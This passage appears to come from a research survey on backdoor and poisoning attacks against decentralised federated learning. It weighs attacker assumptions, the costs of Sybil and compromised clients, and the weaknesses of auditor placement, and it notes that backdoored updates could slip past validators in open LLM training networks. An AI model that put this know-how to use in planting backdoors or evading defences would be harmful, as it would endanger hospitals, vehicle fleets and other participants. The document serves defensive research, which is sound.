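| | Medical text, scale-free | Medical text, regular | Traffic signs, scale-free | Traffic signs, regular |
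|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59.4% | 75.4% | 59.9% | 72.6% |
| Auditors at random positions | 28.8% | 26.9% | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| Auditors at chosen positions | 9.9% | 19.3% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| FLAME at every honest client | 12.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

FLAME had a lower attack success rate than the auditors on medical text with a regular graph, but its accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower across the four tests. Choosing the auditors' positions helped most on the scale-free graphs. The evidence is mixed on regular graphs, where randomly placed auditors did slightly better than deliberately placed ones on traffic signs when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

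These results also depend on which clients the attacker can compromise. Pan and Tang assume that auditors are honest and that fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours are malicious. But on a scale-free graph, the auditors are well-connected clients, which an attacker that knows the graph would try to compromise first. An attacker that takes over a client's only auditor supplies 45% of that client's new model in every round. In the simplified model with 10% removal, such a client settles at about 80% of the attacker's level if its other neighbours are at the same level as it is. Under plain averaging with five neighbours, one of them malicious, it would settle at 60%.

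Putting auditors at the hubs makes good sense if the attacker breaks into clients at random, but it might be worse than no defence if the attacker can choose its targets. A fair test would let the attacker choose which clients to compromise after seeing how the defender picks auditors.

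## Which assumptions are realistic

Whether auditors belong at the hubs depends on which attacker is realistic. Syros and colleagues assume a strong attacker with a map of the network, while both Liu and colleagues and Bouchiha and colleagues assume weaker attackers that start without one. Each group presents its assumptions as reasonable and has arguments for them.

### The case for a strong attacker

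El Mrini and colleagues argue that the communication graph may already be public, for example through published hospital partnerships. A list of partnerships gives an attacker only a guess at the graph, because two hospitals can run clinical trials together for years without exchanging a model. The guess may be good enough to find hubs, since a teaching hospital that works with everyone else probably has many links in the training network too.

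A defence shouldn't depend on the graph staying secret. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A graph is a poor secret because every member knows some of the links, and the links in a hospital consortium may stay the same for years, while the owner of a leaked key can replace it in minutes. However, an attack success rate (ASR) measured against an attacker who knows the whole graph doesn't estimate the risk from one who doesn't.

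Syros and colleagues also argue that one party can control many clients, either by creating fake ones (Sybils) or by breaking into real ones, which may be easier than breaking into a well-protected server. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, assume that working systems with a server keep fake clients out. They argue that a provider whose service admits millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. This is a fair answer for a company like Google, but a decentralised network may have no provider to check for fake clients.

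Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compare the costs of real and fake clients, again with a server. They assume that a hijacked camera or router costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target application. An attacker who needs 200 real clients must therefore buy 20,000 devices, whereas a fake client can run on any of them. They also propose a hybrid attack, which takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients. The table shows how far three attackers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they made up 20% of clients and the server took the median:

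| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 1 real, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |

The eightyfold difference in price, unlike the damage, depends on the assumption that one device in a hundred runs the application. Data from a single real client was nearly enough to match the damage from 200. These attacks lower accuracy without planting a backdoor, but a backdoor attacker has a similar use for real data, because the attacker's models have to stay accurate on clean inputs.

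The remaining argument is that a defence which survives the worst case also survives everything milder, and Syros and colleagues consider powerful attackers useful for comparing defences. Let $S_{\text{weak}}$ and $S_{\text{strong}}$ be the sets of attacks that a weak and a strong attacker can carry out. The strong attacker can do anything the weak one can, so

$$\max_{a \in S_{\text{weak}}} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S_{\text{strong}}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

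A proof that limits how much damage the strong attacker can do also covers the weaker one. An experiment doesn't, because it runs only a few of the strong attacker's options and may miss the best one. A defence that passes the experiment could therefore still fail against an attack that wasn't run, including one available to the weaker attacker.

### The case for a weak attacker

Liu and colleagues assume that malicious clients know only their neighbours, and call this "a rational setting". A participant normally sees only what the protocol gives it access to, and a hospital that turns malicious keeps its existing position in the network. Weak assumptions also make an attack's success more convincing, because if an attacker gets past 13 defences without knowing the network's topology, unrealistic knowledge cannot explain the result.

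*XFED* (2026), which studies attacks on federated classifiers with a server, also drops the assumption that attackers cooperate. Its compromised clients each create their own malicious updates and never communicate. The paper cites real cases of silent malware and argues that an attacker could more realistically control a significant share of clients by compromising devices this way than by creating fake ones.

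A patient attacker could still overcome these limits by joining a network early and waiting. In the standard model of a growing scale-free network, newcomers are more likely to link to clients that already have many links, and a client's expected number of links grows with the square root of the network's size. The hundredth client to join would have about ten times as many links as a newcomer once the network reached 10,000 clients. It would have become a hub without choosing a target or seeing a map of the network. A well-funded attacker might instead pay an insider for the list of links.

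Both approaches take time or money and create more chances of discovery, so the weak attacker may still be a fair description of most malicious participants, but not of the worst one. Researchers who propose a defence should therefore test it against a strong attacker, and those who claim an attack is practical should show that it works with little knowledge. Liu and colleagues only partly show this, because their attackers also need contact with each other.

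### Powers that don't combine freely

To choose which clients to compromise based on their place in the network, an attacker must know the network graph before the attack starts. A threat model is therefore inconsistent if it assumes that the attacker controls the hubs from the first round but works out the graph from the models it receives, unless the attacker learned the graph in an earlier training run.

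Fake identities give an attacker many clients but no hubs, unless newcomers can pick their neighbours freely, as Pasquini and colleagues think they often can. A Sybil attacker doesn't need hubs, however. Suppose 20 honest clients would each accept one malicious neighbour. A single malicious hub linked to all 20 would deliver poisoned models to the same clients as 20 Sybils with one link each, and with the same weight if every client averages its neighbours' models equally. A hub reduces the number of clients an attacker needs, but a Sybil attacker already has plenty of clients and is short of links.

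Live coordination requires a side channel and clients that take part at the same time, and Lian and colleagues point out that arranging both takes resources in a deployed network. Sybils on one machine can communicate without setting up a side channel, but clients compromised separately have to send messages out of someone else's network, where an administrator might notice the traffic.

The more control an attacker needs over each client, the fewer clients they can realistically compromise. Altering the models that a phone sends requires breaking into the phone, whereas feeding it bad examples may not. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker who alters models can control only a tenth as many clients as one who poisons data.

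### How many clients attackers could hold

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on malicious clients at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for manipulated updates. They based these limits on services such as Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, and drew on surveys and discussions with experts rather than counts of real attacks. The attacks and defences they reviewed commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious, and 25% of Gboard's installations would be 250 million phones.

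At an estimated price of about $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying a quarter would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid antimalware software and employ engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Engineers with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a double-digit percentage of the phones, but would probably control the server too.

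Their experiments cover attacks that lower accuracy. With plain averaging and 0.01% of clients manipulating updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They call this highly robust, although the ten-point loss on FEMNIST is large for such a small share of clients. With simple defences, even 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

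Later papers take up this criticism but don't settle which numbers are realistic. *BadSampler* (2024) uses the ranges from Shejwalkar and colleagues for its own attack. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that data poisoning by up to 5% of clients hardly lowered accuracy in detecting spam and Android malware. When 40% of clients were malicious and each poisoned a quarter of its data, accuracy still fell by only about one point. Backdoors aren't supposed to lower accuracy, so these results are of little use in judging backdoor attacks.

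Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do test backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, which is still an unfinished draft. They consider a malicious share of 1% to 10% practical, which is 10 to 1,000 times the limits above. Their server samples ten of 100 clients per round, and the clients differ in data, computing power and connection quality. Under these conditions, attacks that had worked almost everywhere in idealised tests became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset, though several still worked well on images and text. They conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, but a less uniform one than the literature suggests.

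Much of their case depends on random sampling. They calculate that an attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round of ten. An attacker with only four clients would have none in about 65% of rounds. In most of the decentralised protocols described so far, every client takes part in every round, so the same four would send poisoned models to their neighbours each time. This makes such a network easier to attack than one in which a server samples the clients.

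The small shares in Shejwalkar and colleagues don't carry over directly either. In the simplified model of a complete graph, where honest training removes 10% of the backdoor per round, the honest clients' final level depends on the malicious share as follows:

| Malicious share | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final level of the backdoor | 73% | 57% | 31% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

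At the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, the backdoor almost disappears. But on a ring of 10,000 clients with one malicious client, also a share of 0.01%, the backdoor still settles at 57% on the two clients next to the attacker. Only ten clients end up above 5%. A tiny global share makes it hard to backdoor everyone on a sparse graph, but it does not protect the attacker's neighbours, so someone who wants to harm one particular hospital or person needs only a link to them.

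### Hospitals, open networks and vehicles

How much each power costs depends on the network. The table gives rough estimates for three kinds:

| Power | Consortium of hospitals | Network anyone may join | Vehicles with changing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the links before training | Cheap for a member | Dear, unless clients publish their links | Impossible, apart from rough patterns |
| Creating fake clients | Close to impossible | Cheap | Dear if every car needs a certified identity |
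| Taking over real clients | Dear | Dear | Dear one by one, cheaper through a flaw they share |
| Choosing positions | Dear, and pointless if all hospitals are linked | Dear, because honest clients have to accept the links | Impossible in advance, but a car can follow its target |
| Live coordination | Cheap between accomplices | Almost free for Sybils on one machine | Cheap to exchange messages, dear to reach the same car together |

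Swarm learning is the best-known form of serverless training in medicine. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes how it uses a blockchain to admit only authorised participants, which keeps Sybils out. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely because contracts bind organisations such as hospitals and professionals maintain their software. However, an intruder who isn't bound by those contracts could still break into a professionally maintained system.

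The attacker may not need to control many hospitals. In a consortium of 12, one malicious hospital is 8% of the clients. *SwarmMAP*, which trained models to recognise cell types, used three peers to represent three institutions, so one malicious peer would be a third of the network. But Feng and Stiller assume that 30% of clients are malicious, which would take four hospitals out of 12.

Knowing the network's layout would often not help a malicious hospital. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* describes swarm learning as a fully meshed network, in which every organisation is linked to every other. According to *Decentralized Personalization for Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Gossip Contrastive Mutual Learning* (2025), a randomly selected client combines the models in each round and sends everyone the result. No hospital then has a better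 position in the network than another, but whichever one combines the models has a server's power for that round. Unless the others can check the result, a malicious hospital could send them any model it liked when selected, an attack that a threat model based on neighbours and hubs would not cover. With 12 hospitals and 50 rounds, it would have about a 99% chance of being selected at least once.

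The attacker modelled by Syros and colleagues fits a sparser consortium, where each hospital exchanges models with only a few partners and all members know who exchanges with whom. Someone with that information could use it to choose which hospital to break into. It is less clear how many such consortia exist. The original swarm learning study simulated its network by dividing datasets among several nodes. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) reports on a working federation that chose a central hub over peer-to-peer exchange. The hub let the project record and audit each site's approvals in one place and monitor sites in different time zones, and it reduced the work for small sites. The paper acknowledges that the hub is a single point of failure.

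The closest working examples of open networks train large language models over the internet. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), anyone could help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, but each round used only the updates from the 15 participants with the highest scores. *Covenant-72B* (2026) applies the same system to a model with 72 billion parameters. A validator tests how much each update improves the model on small batches of data, and checks that participants trained on the data it assigned them. It also normalises the updates, so an attacker gains little by scaling them up.

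An attacker can easily create identities in such a network, but getting them selected takes work, because each has to do enough useful training to reach the top 15. Two of those places would give the attacker about 13% of a round's updates. An update can improve the model on ordinary text and still contain a backdoor, so the scores don't necessarily expose one. A validator decides whose updates count, so these systems aren't decentralised in the sense used so far. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that no training protocol was fully decentralised at the time. Without a validator, the attacker wouldn't have to score well but would need links to honest clients.

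**Vehicles.** Bouchiha and colleagues mention connected cars that learn together to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians, but their experiments use a fixed graph. Suppose there are 10,000 cars, ten of them malicious, and each exchanges models with 20 random cars a day. An honest car has a 2% chance of meeting a malicious one on any given day, and a 45% chance over a month. If two cars that meet average their models equally, one meeting with a malicious car raises a clean car to half the attacker's level. Five meetings with clean cars then bring it below 2% of the attacker's level, even if training removes none of the backdoor.

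Ten malicious cars at random positions would therefore have little lasting effect on any particular car. An attacker that follows its target, or parks outside a taxi depot, can keep renewing the backdoor. A flaw in software shared by a whole fleet would be worse, because an attacker could use it to take over thousands of cars at once, though it could not choose which ones.

None of the papers on these systems documents a real backdoor attack on a decentralised network. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few working systems seem to operate without any central coordination, and some of those are only tests. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), for example, identifies a few trial deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning (training by reward) but no active one that paid its participants. Victims of a successful backdoor might also not notice it.

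### What small simulations can support

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from simulations with 10 to 60 clients, partly because of practical limits. Syros and colleagues ran all their clients on a single machine without graphics processors, and each CIFAR-10 experiment took about 19 hours with 30 clients and a small model. Larger tests are possible, though. In *Practical Federated Learning without a Server*, Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues (2025) tested the efficiency of a serverless system with up to 1,000 clients, but not its resistance to backdoors.

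A network of 10 to 60 clients is realistic for a hospital consortium. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the range for training between organisations at two to 100. Networks of phones or cars are far larger, and small simulations misrepresent them in two ways. First, one malicious client is 10% of a network of ten and 1.7% of a network of 60, so simulating a malicious share of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 clients. Second, the distances between clients are too short. In the 60-client small-world graph that Syros and colleagues used, clients were 1.9 hops apart on average and never more than three. In a random network of a million clients with 12 neighbours each, the average would be between five and six hops, which gives honest training more opportunity to weaken a backdoor as it spreads.

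A hospital that trains on patient records can't assume that an attack success rate measured on an image benchmark applies to it. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, Chen and colleagues found that one attack worked consistently, while DBA and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates. On another table of records, DBA did well at one poisoning ratio, but accuracy collapsed, which would have given the attack away.

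Chen and colleagues also object to reporting the ASR from the last round alone, because an unstable attack may happen to peak there. They average the ASR over the last tenth of training and report how much it varies. Doing the same would help in decentralised experiments, many of which consist of three or five short runs.

One clear failure in a small simulation is enough to prove that a defence isn't reliable, and a comparison on the same graph can show that attacks from hubs work better than attacks from random clients. But small simulations can't show how often an attack would succeed in a network of a different size, with different data and a much smaller share of malicious clients. A test with 1,000 clients, one to ten of them malicious, on a sparse graph and with both images and patient records would give a better estimate. It should report the attack success rate for the attackers'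 neighbours separately, since they may be the only clients the backdoor reaches.
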